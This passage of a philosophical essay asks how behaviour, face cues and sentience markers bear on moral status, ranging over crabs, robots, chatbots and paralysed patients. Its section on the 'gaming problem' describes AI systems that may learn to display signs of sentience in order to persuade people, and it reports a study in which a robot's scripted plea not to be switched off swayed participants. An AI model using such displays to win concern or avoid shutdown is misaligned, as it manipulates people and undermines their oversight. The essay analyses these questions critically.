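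Danaher's test would often overrule the sense of a face. The old doll seems to watch its owner, but it has never done anything, so it fails at the first comparison. Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face that can smile, smirk and raise its eyebrows, received Saudi citizenship in 2017, when its conversation and movement were still rather limited. A face like that may make a strong impression in a minute, but Danaher wants consistent performance over time and in different circumstances. He gives the example of a friend who limps into your office whimpering about a sore leg. If you see the friend running the next day, and learn that nobody else has heard about the leg, you have good reason to think it was an act. You can reach that conclusion from the friend's behaviour alone. The diner and his daughter could compare the crab with other animals in the same way and reach the same verdict, despite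 their opposite feelings about it.

### Grounds for belief and the robot dog

Müller objects that having sufficient grounds to believe something doesn't make it true. A robot may walk, swim and quack like a duck without being a duck or having a duck's moral status, and its makers may have designed it to make us think otherwise. Sven Nyholm similarly argues that a being's capacity to feel is what ultimately matters, however good the behavioural evidence.

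In *What Matters for Moral Status* (2021), Danaher replies that Nyholm has confused the question of what property gives a being moral status with the question of what evidence we can have that a being has that property. Ethical behaviourism is an answer only to the second, so Danaher can agree with Nyholm about the first.

That is a fair reply, but it makes the theory more modest than it first appeared. In 2020 Danaher wrote that what goes on inside "does not matter from an ethical perspective". If sentience is what gives a being moral status, then what goes on inside matters a great deal, and we rely on behaviour only because we can't see in. A judgment based on behaviour could then be reasonable and still be wrong. Danaher would answer that we could never discover the mistake. He says we could never confirm that a being was a zombie, behaving like a person but experiencing nothing. So the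 dispute is about whether anything besides behaviour could be evidence that a being lacks the sentience its behaviour suggests.

Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues that it can. When a man hits a dog, the dog screams, shrinks away and avoids him afterwards. The best explanation is that the blow hurt, and since we think that suffering matters, we conclude that the dog has moral status. Now suppose that a robot dog does all the same things. Two explanations are available:

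- The robot dog screams and shrinks away because it feels pain.
- The robot dog screams and shrinks away because engineers designed it to simulate this when someone hits it.

Smids noted that nobody had any idea how to build a robot dog that could feel pain, and that doing so would have complicated the design without improving the product. A real dog, unlike the robot, has nerves and a brain like ours and shares an ancestor with us. Smids doesn't say that only flesh can feel, but what we know about flesh gives us a reason to take the real dog's scream as a sign of pain, a reason we don't have with the robot's.

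Danaher had already answered a version of this objection from the philosopher Michael Hauskeller. Danaher pointed out that parents may one day design their children by genetic engineering, and that we would not deny those children moral status because they were planned. This is true, but Smids doesn't deny that designed things can matter. He asks whether the design explains the behaviour without any pain. An engineered baby with a wet nappy presumably cries for the same reason as any other baby, and not because a designer added the crying to make it look uncomfortable.

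In 2021 Danaher conceded to Smids that nobody can be strictly neutral about what gives a being moral status, since pain behaviour is evidence of moral status only if pain is relevant to it. He also accepted that inference to the best explanation is one way to apply his theory. But he still thinks other evidence is too unreliable to override behavioural evidence. Some people with congenital hydrocephalus lack brain structures that most people have but behave fairly normally, and he thinks it would be monstrous to disregard them because of a scan. He argues similarly about an imaginary sea slug, borrowed from the philosopher Henry Shevlin, that reacts to injury much as a more complex animal does, but through mechanisms in its skin and without a central nervous system. Most people would hesitate to say that it suffers, but Danaher thinks this hesitation begs the question, because we only know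 what nervous systems do from watching how beings that have them behave.

He is right that this knowledge came from behaviour, but we can use it to correct how we interpret behaviour. A man with a severed spinal cord may jerk his foot away from a pin and then report that he felt nothing. Doctors learned from patients like him that the cord can produce this movement by itself. If they later see the same movement in a patient with the same injury who can't speak, they have a reason not to read it as pain in the foot. The hydrocephalus example is a reason to distrust simple rules about brain parts, but not a reason to ignore the fact that somebody programmed a scream.

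Sebastian Köhler's *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* uses an older example from the philosophy of mind to reach the same conclusion. It describes a "Blockhead twin", a creature that behaves exactly like a certain human being because a chip inside it lists every input that person could ever meet and the response to each. If we could save only one of them from a falling boulder, we should save the human being. Danaher can reply that the two aren't equivalent, since he counts the workings of the brain as behaviour and the twin has only a list. But that reply commits him to something very close to functionalism, the theory that to have a mind is to have internal states that play the right causal roles. Köhler argues more broadly that our judgments about moral status tend to follow our judgments about which things have minds. If he is right, we can't avoid the argument about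 minds by adopting a rule about behaviour.

### Several markers

Birch (2024) takes on that argument in *The Edge of Sentience* without expecting to win it. He asks whether an animal is a "sentience candidate" rather than asking for proof that it is sentient. The evidence must show a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough for people to identify the risks to the animal's welfare and design precautions. Researchers build the case from markers, which are features of an animal's behaviour or nervous system that make sentience more likely.

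One of Birch's examples is the hermit crab, which lives in empty shells and prefers some kinds to others. When researchers gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, the crabs tolerated higher voltages before abandoning a better shell. A simple reflex would not do this, because it would respond to the shock regardless of the shell's quality. Birch infers that the crab represents the value of its shell and weighs it against the badness of staying. He thinks this sort of evaluation raises the probability of sentience, while merely flexible behaviour, which is common throughout the animal kingdom, does not.

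No single marker settles the matter. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position on the board, presumably without minding. People also constantly make trade-offs among their muscles to stand upright, and are unaware of most of them. The crab might also be making trade-offs without awareness.

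This is why the method needs several markers, preferably independent ones. Suppose a crab also guards an injured leg, learns to avoid the place where it was injured, and stops guarding the leg after a local anaesthetic. Each of these might have an explanation that doesn't involve feeling. But the explanation for the trade-off is unlikely to explain the effect of the anaesthetic as well, whereas pain would explain everything. Evidence about the nervous system can strengthen or weaken the case. Birch also looks at learning, attention, working memory and planning, because an animal might be sentient without feeling pain. He warns against using intelligence or brain size as a substitute.

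On this basis, Birch counts crabs, lobsters, octopuses and adult insects as sentience candidates. He classes spiders, snails and some prawns only as "investigation priorities", animals that fall short on present evidence but might become candidates with more research. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that some of these may be just as sentient as the candidates but less studied. They also find it unclear why Birch treats theories that locate consciousness in the midbrain as credible but dismisses sentience in plants as speculation. Birch admits that some of his classifications are judgement calls. An expert panel could exclude adult insects from the candidates without making an obvious mistake.

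Still, the method gives the diner reasons he could explain to someone who felt differently about crabs, and it does not depend on whether a crab has a readable expression. Birch also uses it to propose, for public debate, that a ban on boiling such animals alive without stunning them first would be a proportionate precaution.

### When a system can copy the markers

Ethical behaviourism and the marker method differ in how they treat what Birch calls the gaming problem. An AI system or its designer may learn which features people treat as signs of sentience, and the system may show those features for that reason, even if nobody intends to deceive. A large language model learns by predicting text written by people, who have written a great deal about pain, fear and loneliness. It can therefore produce a moving description of loneliness whether or not it has ever felt anything.

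Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* says that any marker of sentience in an AI system may be there because the system is sentient or because it has learned how to persuade us that it is. The second possibility is hardly a concern with hermit crabs, since they can't read about the trade-off test. *The edge of sentience in AI*, a commentary on Birch's chapter, adds that intelligence helps researchers studying animals, because an intelligent animal has more ways to make its sentience obvious, but makes it easier for an AI system to imitate the markers.

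Birch recommends discounting any marker we have reason to think a system has gamed. We can only apply this rule if we know something about how the system came to behave as it does, which is close to what Smids said about the robot dog. Danaher responds that people can game every test for a mental capacity. They beat lie detectors by controlling their breathing and clenching their muscles, and can fool brain scans by fixing their attention on something else. He thinks the best we can do is keep updating the tests and insist on diverse and robust criteria.

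Diverse markers help only if the system could not have learned them all from one source. Ten neighbours who report a burglary are less convincing if nine of them heard about it from the tenth. When a language model speaks of being in pain, asks for mercy and later recalls the episode with distress, these look like three markers, but it may have learned all of them from the same human writing. The marker method works for crabs because their markers are fairly independent, and training on human behaviour removes much of that independence.

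Birch would look instead for "deep computational markers", which concern how a system processes information rather than the text it produces. He takes them from scientific theories of consciousness, such as global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. If engineers found that an AI system had developed something like a global workspace in training, without anyone deliberately building one in, Birch would treat the system as a sentience candidate. This evidence is harder to fake with well-chosen words. But it is only as reliable as the theory behind it, and these theories depend on the assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness, which many philosophers and scientists deny.

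A marker that someone has gamed is not evidence for or against sentience. Birch's 2025 manifesto on AI consciousness warned about the illusion of a persistent conversation partner behind a chatbot's replies. A response, *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, agrees that the illusion leads people to attribute consciousness without good reason, and that tests should include features of a system's architecture. It adds that a chatbot could still be conscious even if people believe it is for bad reasons. Similarly, someone who believes the house is on fire only because they dreamed it could still be right.

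Schwitzgebel has become more pessimistic about finding out whether AI systems are conscious. In a 2026 draft of *AI and Consciousness*, he argues that near-term AI consciousness might be impossible, though not obviously so, and that nobody, including the experts, will know, because "all is fog". If he is right, the capacity view can be correct about what gives an AI system moral status without enabling us to tell whether a particular system has it. We could have faced the same problem with crabs, and some doubt about them remains. But crabs did not get their way of weighing a shock against a good shell from us, so researchers can at least keep adding evidence from behavior the crabs could not have copied.

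## What sets the feeling off

Psychologists can study the sense of a face by showing people a picture, a film or a robot, varying one feature at a time, such as the size of its eyes, and asking how alive it looks, whether it could feel pain, or how wrong it would be to harm it. They call the way people come to attribute thought and feeling to things "mind perception". Some features trigger the sense of a face just as well in cars and tomatoes. That sense is better evidence of moral status the more closely its triggers correlate with a morally relevant capacity.

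### The bullying triangle

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film about two and a half minutes long in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They moved cardboard shapes slightly on a sheet of lit glass and photographed each position. The shapes have no eyes, limbs or voices.

Thirty-four female students watched the film and were asked only to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "He". The other 33 described the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, who turns up with another man. The men fight, the couple escape, and the first man breaks down the walls in a rage.

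A second group of 36 were told to treat the shapes as people, so their answers can't show that anyone would do so unprompted. But they largely agreed about what kind of people the shapes were. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, quarrelsome, a bully or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house because it was frightened or wanted to get away from the fight. Heider and Simmel thought these judgements came mostly from the movements. The large triangle seemed strong because it kept hitting the small one until the small one lay still against the wall, and probably less because of its size. When they ran the film backwards for another 44 students, all but two still saw human actions, but the stories varied much more. One student, for example, wrote about Man, Woman and Evil in a prison cell that represented Fate.

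For decades many researchers went on using the original film, which raised the question of whether it was special. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* tested this with 66 people and 32 new colour films. In *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026) used a computer program to generate the movements of two plain dots. In pilot tests, viewers said without prompting that the dots were interacting. In the main experiments, Varrier and colleagues told viewers that the dots stood for two children in a park, and varied how directly one dot pursued the other in seven steps. Viewers saw more of a chase as the pursuit became more direct. For most viewers, the impression rose steeply over part of the range. The steep part differed from person to person, and people who repeated the test about two months later largely kept their own pattern.

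So one viewer may see a chase where another sees two dots drifting, because the viewers themselves differ. The diner and his daughter may also differ in how readily they see a crab in the tank as somebody, before either has learned anything about crabs.

Outside a cinema or laboratory, a thing that pursues, flees and reacts to what others do is usually an animal that wants something. The cue is therefore connected with agency, but in Heider and Simmel's film only the people moving the cardboard had aims. The experiment also provides little evidence about moral concern, because nobody asked the students whether they minded what happened to the disc.

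### From tomatoes to dolls

People also see faces in trees, fruit and household objects, which psychologists call face pareidolia. For *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain* (2020), Wardle, Taubert and colleagues collected photographs of 32 objects with an apparent face, 32 similar objects without one, each matched to a face-like object, and 32 human faces. Twenty people rated how easily they could see a face in each picture, from 0 to 10. The average was 6.3 for the face-like objects, 0.7 for the matched objects and almost 10 for the human faces.

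Wardle and colleagues then measured magnetic activity in 22 people's brains as they looked at the pictures. The difference between face-like objects and their partners was clearest after about 160 milliseconds, at the same time as the first peak for human faces. But by about 250 milliseconds, the brain represented the face-like objects much as it represented ordinary ones. Wardle and colleagues conclude that people have a fast face detector that misses very little but produces many false alarms, which the brain soon corrects.

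People still see the face after the correction. *Illusory faces are more likely to be perceived as male than female* (2022) found that people give such faces an age, a sex and an expression. According to ScienceAlert, participants saw 34 per cent of the images as happy and 14 per cent as angry, and rated 90 per cent of them as male on average. Wardle, Paranjape and Baker (2023), in *Children perceive illusory faces in objects as male more often than female*, found the same bias in 412 people aged from 4 to 80. Alais, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A shared mechanism for facial expression in human faces and face pareidolia*, found that an illusory face's expression looks more like that of the face before it than it otherwise would, as also happens with human faces.

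When people see a cheerful young man in a face-like pattern on a tomato, the maleness and cheerfulness must come from them, because a tomato has no sex or mood. But they still eat the tomato, so such a pattern can evidently give the impression of a person without arousing much concern.

Looser and Wheatley (2010), in *The Tipping Point of Animacy*, tested how human a face has to be before it looks alive. They took photographs of 20 dolls, statues and similar figures, paired each with a photograph of a person who looked like it, and used software to blend the two in even steps. Sixty students rated 220 of these blends on a scale from "definitely alive" to "definitely not alive". A blend had to be 64 per cent human to be as likely to look alive as not, whereas 50 per cent would have been enough if the students had responded simply to the amount of human in the picture. When they scrolled through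 the pictures to find the first one that looked alive, they stopped at 67 per cent on average.

The change from doll to person was also fairly abrupt. Another 25 people saw two pictures in quick succession and had to say whether they were identical. They did best when the pictures lay on opposite sides of the boundary, even though pairs elsewhere on the scale differed physically by the same amount. Pleasantness, by contrast, rose steadily from doll to human, so the students weren't just calling the more pleasant faces alive.

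Looser and Wheatley then showed 27 students only an eye, a mouth, a nose or a patch of skin. Ratings of the eye alone accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in ratings of the whole face, and the mouth added only another 5 per cent. This helps explain why the old doll's glass eyes contribute so much more to the feeling than its painted lips.

These results should encourage anyone who trusts the sense of a face. People are hard to fool when they have time to look at a still picture, and the difference they detect, between human beings and dolls, matters morally. But they judge by resemblance to a human face. When a doll was less realistic, its picture needed a larger share of the human photograph before it looked alive. A better sculptor could therefore bring a doll closer to looking alive without bringing it any closer to feeling something, and a crab, which hardly resembles a human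 being, might never come close to looking alive by this standard. Looser and Wheatley left open whether people are as sensitive to life in animals, and *Perceiving Animacy in Own-and Other-Species Faces* has since taken up the question of other species.

People credit a cardboard triangle with jealousy but deny life to a well-made doll, probably in part because the triangle moves. But the experimenters also asked different questions. Heider and Simmel asked what happened in a film, and a viewer can call a triangle a bully, as readers might a character in a novel, without believing there is anyone to blame. Looser and Wheatley asked whether a face looked alive. The sense that something has a face falls somewhere between these two kinds of judgment, because the doll's owner does more than tell a story about her doll but doesn't believe that it is watching her.

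### Two dimensions of mind

Whether something seems to have a mind is more than one question. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which more than two thousand people compared thirteen characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, a robot and God. For each pair, people said which character was better able to do something, such as feel pain, plan or remember.

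The ratings for the survey's eighteen capacities fell into two groups. Characters that people thought capable of fear tended to get high ratings for hunger, pain and pleasure too. Characters that people thought capable of planning also rated high on memory, thought and self-control. Gray, Gray and Wegner called these two dimensions of mind perception "experience" and "agency". People saw an ordinary adult as having a lot of both, a baby as having plenty of experience but little agency, and God as having the opposite. They saw the robot as having a moderate amount of agency and almost no experience.

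Survey respondents said it would pain them more to harm a character they saw as having more experience, and they thought a character they saw as having more agency deserved more punishment if it did wrong. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) cite the survey when they note that people may credit an artefact with a lot of agency but little of what makes something a moral patient.

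The dimensions correspond to two of the feelings in the sense of a face, with agency matching respect and experience matching discomfort at causing harm. Experience in this sense is close to sentience, although Gray, Gray and Wegner included more complicated states, such as pride and embarrassment. But they measured what people think dogs and robots can feel, and a survey of opinion can't settle whether people are right.

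People can also judge the dimensions alike when they know little about what they are judging. Looser and Wheatley asked some of their students to return two months later and judge whether the blended faces could make a plan, could feel pain, and had a mind. For the 25 whose answers they used, all three judgements changed at about the same point as the judgement that the face was alive. People know that babies feel more than they plan, but they have no such knowledge about a stranger in a photograph, so they seem to attribute a whole mind to a face that looks alive.

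### Big eyes and broad faces

The Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz suggested that certain features, which he called the baby schema, make people want to look after a creature. His list included a large head, a high forehead, big eyes, chubby cheeks, a small nose and mouth, short thick limbs and a plump body. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* points out that he relied on looking at examples and measured nothing, so later researchers had to find out which features matter.

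For *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* (2009), Glocker, Langleben and colleagues altered photographs of real infants, giving some a rounder face and higher forehead and others a narrower face and lower forehead. The 122 students who took part found the rounder versions cuter than the narrower ones and the originals, and felt more motivated to take care of them. Glocker and colleagues describe this as the first experimental proof of the effect in actual infant faces.

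Editing an infant's photograph does not make the infant more able to feel hunger, so this difference in concern had nothing to do with sentience. The effect also extends beyond infants. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, tested it on children aged three to six with pictures of people, dogs and cats. *Isn't It Cute* tested it on cars by enlarging the headlights and making similar changes to the fronts, then asking 57 people how cute the cars were while recording their facial muscle activity. People responded more warmly to the baby-faced cars, both at first and on a second viewing.

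Cuteness can affect what people believe about someone's mind, as well as how much affection they feel. *In the mind of the beholder* cites evidence that adults judge cuter infants to be more capable, with better social, communicative and cognitive abilities. In 2026, *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* extended the idea to names and AI avatars.

Infant proportions are a sign of youth, and the young need feeding and protecting. A kitten loses many of these proportions as it grows into a cat, but it keeps the capacity to suffer. The baby schema may therefore be a good guide to which of two cats needs help without indicating which of them can feel.

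Direct gaze is more closely connected with having a mind. In 2016, Khalid, Deska and Hugenberg reported four studies in which people attributed a more sophisticated mind to a face looking straight at them than to a face looking away. *In the mind of the beholder* also mentions research in which adults preferred infant faces whose eyes were closer to meeting their own. When a cow lifts its head and turns towards a walker, its gaze is evidence of perception and attention, but not, by itself, of feeling. In a portrait photograph, the direction of the eyes shows only where the sitter was looking at that moment, and she had the same mind when she looked away.

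Face width is harder to defend as evidence of moral status. *Social Perception of Illusory Faces*, a 2025 study, describes earlier work in which people judged men and women to be more aggressive and dominant if their faces were wide relative to the distance from brow to upper lip. In 2018, Deska and colleagues reported that people also see faces with these proportions as less fully human and credit them with less sophisticated minds. Nobody has any reason to think that a broad-faced man feels less or thinks less well than a narrow-faced one. Both are moral patients, and people who see less mind in the broad-faced man are mistaken.

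### When harm comes first

The experiments so far fit the idea that people see signs of a mind and then become concerned about its owner. Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, found that the inference can also run in the opposite direction, from harm to mind. In four experiments, people attributed more mind to unconscious victims, including a robot, a corpse and a patient in a persistent vegetative state, after learning that someone had deliberately harmed them.

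*People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a story that participants read in one of two versions. In one, a nurse intentionally unplugged a vegetative patient's food supply, and in the other, she did her job. Those who read about the unplugging attributed more mind to the patient, although only the nurse's conduct differed between the versions.

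Swiderska and Kuester explain the effect by the moral dyad, the idea that people think of a wrong as having both a wrongdoer and a victim. When readers see a nurse act cruelly, they expect a victim, so they attribute enough of a mind to the patient for the patient to be one. Küster and Swiderska (2020) tested this in *Seeing the mind of robots* with illustrated stories about artificial entities, and again found that harm increased the mind people saw in them. Kindness may have a similar effect. In an experiment by Tanibe and colleagues, watching somebody help a damaged robot raised people's estimate of what it could experience.

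Using the sense of a face as evidence can be circular. Suppose a visitor is upset to see a boy pulling the arms off a doll. The doll begins to seem like somebody because the act looks cruel. If the visitor then argues that the boy is doing wrong because the doll is somebody, he is using his own reaction to support itself. Siegel's Jill, who sees anger in Jack's face because she already believes he is angry, makes the same kind of mistake. The visitor may still be right to stop the boy, but he needs a different reason.

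The other person's cruelty might sometimes be a clue that the victim can suffer, since tormentors usually choose victims who can. A nurse who has spent months with a patient could know something about him that a reader doesn't, so a reader who learned that she hated him might reasonably wonder whether he was more aware than the doctors thought. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the corpse, which also seemed to have more of a mind even though it can't have been aware of anything. *The harm made mind* (Bownds, 2013) quotes the researchers' conclusion that people often make "an intuitive cognitive error" in such cases.

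In the fifth experiment, however, when the victim was conscious to begin with, learning about the harm made people see less of a mind in it, as in other research on dehumanisation. So perceiving harm can mislead people into seeing a mind in a corpse or too little of one in a living person.

### The robot that asked to stay on

People's responses to stories about corpses may not predict what they do when something in the same room begs for mercy. For *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had participants, mostly students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant planned a week's activities with it and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter secretly controlled the conversation from another room, and afterwards told participants over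 a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

Of the 85 participants whose results counted, 43 heard the robot cry "Please do not switch me off!" and say it was scared. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear the plea. Among those who switched it off, people who had heard the plea waited about 10 seconds on average, compared with less than 5 for the rest.

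Horstmann and colleagues also varied how sociable the robot was. In the friendly version it joked and talked about its coming birthday, while in the other it stuck to the task. This made no significant difference to how many people left it on. People hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds, when the businesslike robot pleaded not to be switched off, perhaps because the plea clashed with its earlier behavior. They liked the friendly robot better, and this liking was associated with more stress after they had been asked to switch it off.

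The plea evidently influenced people, but not always by making them feel that someone was there. Some of those who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or that it didn't want to be switched off. Others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of doing something wrong, or said they simply had the choice. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 30 switched the robot off anyway. In an earlier experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, participants showed compassion for a robot that seemed to suffer electric shocks, yet all of them followed instructions and gave it the maximum voltage.

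Horstmann and colleagues explain such reactions with the media equation theory of Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, which holds that people treat machines socially without thinking about it. For thousands of years, only human beings talked, joked and objected, so it was safe to respond socially to anything that did. If that is right, the response developed when these cues were very reliable, and engineers have since built machines that produce them. As with Smids's robot dog, Nao's design explains its behaviour, since researchers wrote its plea to see what people would do.

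In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), Ladak, Harris and Anthis compared many more features, using written descriptions instead of robots. They showed 1,163 people in the United States 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings and asked which of each pair it would be more wrong to harm. The beings varied at random in seven of eleven features, such as how intelligent they were or whether they had a body. This randomness let the researchers estimate how much each feature by itself raised the chance that people would choose a being.

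All eleven features affected which beings were chosen. Acting on moral judgements "to a great extent" instead of "not at all" raised a being's chance of selection by about 24 percentage points, and expressing emotions raised it by 22. Recognising other people's emotions and cooperating with humans each added 18 points, and having a humanlike body rather than no body added 16. Trying to avoid damage added only 12, and command of human language 11.

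The capacity view would predict a different order. A newborn baby is a moral patient even though it can't act on moral judgements or cooperate, and an uncooperative being can still feel pain. Avoiding damage, the feature closest to what biologists look for in crabs, counted for less than a humanlike body. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people find AI threatening and so give it moral consideration only if it means well. If so, people's answers would partly be judgements about which AIs to trust.

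The experiment is limited as a study of the sense of a face because participants compared beings in two columns of a table, which is very different from meeting one and looking into its eyes. They also had to choose one being from each pair, so the results don't show that they thought it wrong to harm either. But the results do show that people give weight to a being's humanlike appearance and good manners when reasoning about moral concern, even with no face in front of them.

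### Which cues go with sentience

A cue is some evidence of sentience if it is more common among beings that can feel than among those that can't. Whether it is can depend on the setting. Among animals, the cues in these experiments sort roughly as follows.

| Cue | Connection with sentience in animals | Where the cue appears without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed pain, such as crying out or pulling away | Usually close, though a reflex can look similar | Nao's scripted plea |
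| Movement that responds to others | Moderate, and closer to agency than to feeling | The triangles of Heider and Simmel |
| A gaze that turns and follows | Some, since it shows attention | A doll whose glass eyes catch the light |
| A face that looks human and alive | Good for recognising humans, poor for other species | A very well-made waxwork |
| A face-like pattern | Weak | A cut tomato |
| Infant proportions | None beyond a sign of youth | The car fronts in *Isn’t It Cute* |
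| Width of the face | None | Not applicable, since it varies among people who can all feel |
| Deliberate harm by someone else | Little or none | The corpse in *The Harm-Made Mind* |

Expressed pain and responsive movement stand out because they normally depend on what is going on inside the animal. A dog's yelp, unlike the width of its muzzle, comes from the same nervous system that would produce any suffering. But movement needs to be interpreted carefully, since Birch gives merely flexible behaviour much less weight than a trade-off like the hermit crab's.

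People also can't easily tell which of these cues has moved them. Looser and Wheatley mention a study in which participants' ratings of how attractive faces were varied with the size of the pupils in the photographs, though the participants didn't realise it. Someone who feels protective towards a seal pup might put it down to the pup's distress when he is responding mostly to its big eyes. He can check by imagining one cue changed at a time, as the experimenters did with photographs. If he wouldn't feel protective towards a plain, narrow-faced seal making the same noise, then the noise isn't what moved him.

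The daughter in the restaurant is moved by the crab's retreat from the hand, not by a baby face, humanlike eyes or a history of cooperation, all of which the crab lacks. The retreat doesn't prove that the crab feels anything, but it is one of the better cues available because it depends on how the crab works.

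## When someone is there and the feeling does not come

Unlike a crab that backs away from a diner's hand, a being that can't move gives people nothing to notice, however much it feels. In the 1980s, surgeons tied off a blood vessel near the heart of Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who weighed 1 pound 11 ounces. Kahler (2001), in *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals*, reports a lecture in which the anaesthetist Benjamin Lee said that Jeffrey had no anaesthetic, only pancuronium, which paralyses the muscles but does nothing for pain. Jeffrey died a month later. A doctor had assured his mother that he would have an anaesthetic, and she learned from his medical records that he hadn't. Carlsmith, who describes the operation a little inaccurately as open-heart surgery, adds that the doctor told her nobody had ever demonstrated that babies feel pain.

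Anyone watching Jeffrey's face during the operation would have seen it stay still, because the drug had paralysed him. The baby's face would have stayed still whatever he felt, so its stillness was no evidence that he felt nothing.

A doctor who withheld pain relief from a baby may still have pitied it and feared that the drug would kill it. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a 1980s report that 77 per cent of newborns who had this operation received muscle relaxants alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. But when a newspaper article claimed that almost all premature babies had until recently gone without any anaesthetic, the assistant director of an infant special care unit called this "totally baseless" in a letter printed in the Los Angeles Times (*Search for Relief From Pain*, 1991). According to *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, many clinicians who withheld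 painkillers cited the risks of opiates, not evidence that babies were insensitive.

Other doctors did deny infants' pain, and they had theories to support them. *Infant Pain Denial* (Fernández-Fontecha, 2025) traces the denial from 1890 to 1950 and connects it with a struggle for recognition among child study, behavioural psychology and paediatrics. *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988; first published 1987) lists the arguments that later doctors inherited. Newborns supposedly responded to injury without using the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and wouldn't remember the pain anyway. Their nerves also lacked full coats of myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals. This last argument fails because pain signals in adults also travel along fibres with little or no myelin. Incomplete myelin only slows the signal, which has a short distance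 to travel in a baby.

Anand and Hickey also collected positive evidence. Babies' heart rates rose during painful procedures and fell when something harmless caught their attention. In one study, 90 per cent of circumcised babies behaved differently for more than 22 hours afterwards, compared with 16 per cent of uncircumcised babies. A similar study found no such change in babies who had a local anaesthetic.

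The best-known evidence came from a trial with 16 premature babies who were having the same operation as Jeffrey. All of them received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug, and eight also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. Because all the babies were paralysed, a person watching their faces could not have told the two groups apart. In the results reprinted in *Discovering Pain in Newborn Infants* (Anand, 2019), the babies without fentanyl had a much larger hormonal stress response, and they had circulatory and metabolic complications after the operation.

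Even this did not prove that babies feel pain, since a body can release stress hormones without any experience. Anand and Hickey admitted that none of their data showed whether newborns experience pain as older children do, but they concluded that humane considerations should apply to babies as forcefully as to anyone else. In September 1987, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended general anaesthesia wherever possible, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Painkillers Recommended for Surgery on Premature Babies*.

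### Kate Bainbridge

Unlike Jeffrey, who could never tell anyone what the operation had been like, Kate Bainbridge could describe what happened to her. *Cognitive recovery from 'persistent vegetative state'* (Wilson, Gracey and Bainbridge, 2001), which she co-wrote, gives her medical history. At 26 she developed a severe disease of the brain and spinal cord. For six months she was either in a vegetative state, in which patients sleep and wake but show no awareness, or in a minimally conscious state, in which the signs of awareness are faint and irregular. Then she began to respond. Two years after her illness she used a wheelchair and communicated by pointing to letters on a board, but she scored normally on tests of reasoning and verbal ability.

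In a passage that Carlsmith takes from Birch's book, Bainbridge recalled her terror when staff used suction in her mouth, and said she held her breath to try to escape the pain. Lean quotes her in *I was in a coma but I could hear every word* as saying she felt trapped inside her body, full of questions she couldn't ask. Birch told 80,000 Hours that Bainbridge's doctors treated her as though she needed no pain relief. He added that in 1994, when the science of consciousness barely existed, an expert taskforce declared with great confidence that such patients were not conscious.

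The medical history supports her account. Wilson and colleagues report that she became distressed when asked about her time in hospital, and that a year later she could discuss it calmly but was still angry about how the first hospital had treated her. But such memories are hard to date. She may have felt nothing in the early weeks and become aware later, while still unable to show it. Her doctors would then have been right at first and wrong later, and her face would not have shown them the change.

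A brain scan had already suggested that she might be aware. According to Scientific American's *Regaining Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues showed her photographs of her friends and family, and her brain responded much as a healthy person's would. The scan wasn't conclusive, because a brain can process a face without the person being aware of it. But it did show that she was responding in some way to the faces in the photographs, even though her expression didn't show it.

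A stroke in 2010 left Kate Allatt fully conscious but unable to move, as pancuronium had left Jeffrey. She recalls in *'It was like being buried alive'* that her friends and doctors thought she was in a vegetative state.

### Still faces and damaged ones

Most people with paralysed faces can talk, walk and wave, so nobody doubts that they are conscious. Even so, a face that doesn't move can make other people respond less warmly. Kathleen Bogart, a psychologist who studies this, was born with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that paralyses the face. In *Communicating Without the Face* (2014), Bogart, Linda Tickle-Degnen and Nalini Ambady showed viewers videos of people with facial paralysis. The viewers formed less favourable impressions of those with severe paralysis, but liked people better if they put more expression into their voices and bodies. In an earlier study, the same researchers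 found that people born with facial paralysis used their voices and bodies more expressively than people who developed it later.

The viewers were judging things such as how happy someone seemed, not whether anyone was there. They could underrate a woman's happiness without denying that she can be happy. Still, their impression depended on a few facial muscles that have nothing to do with how much she feels.

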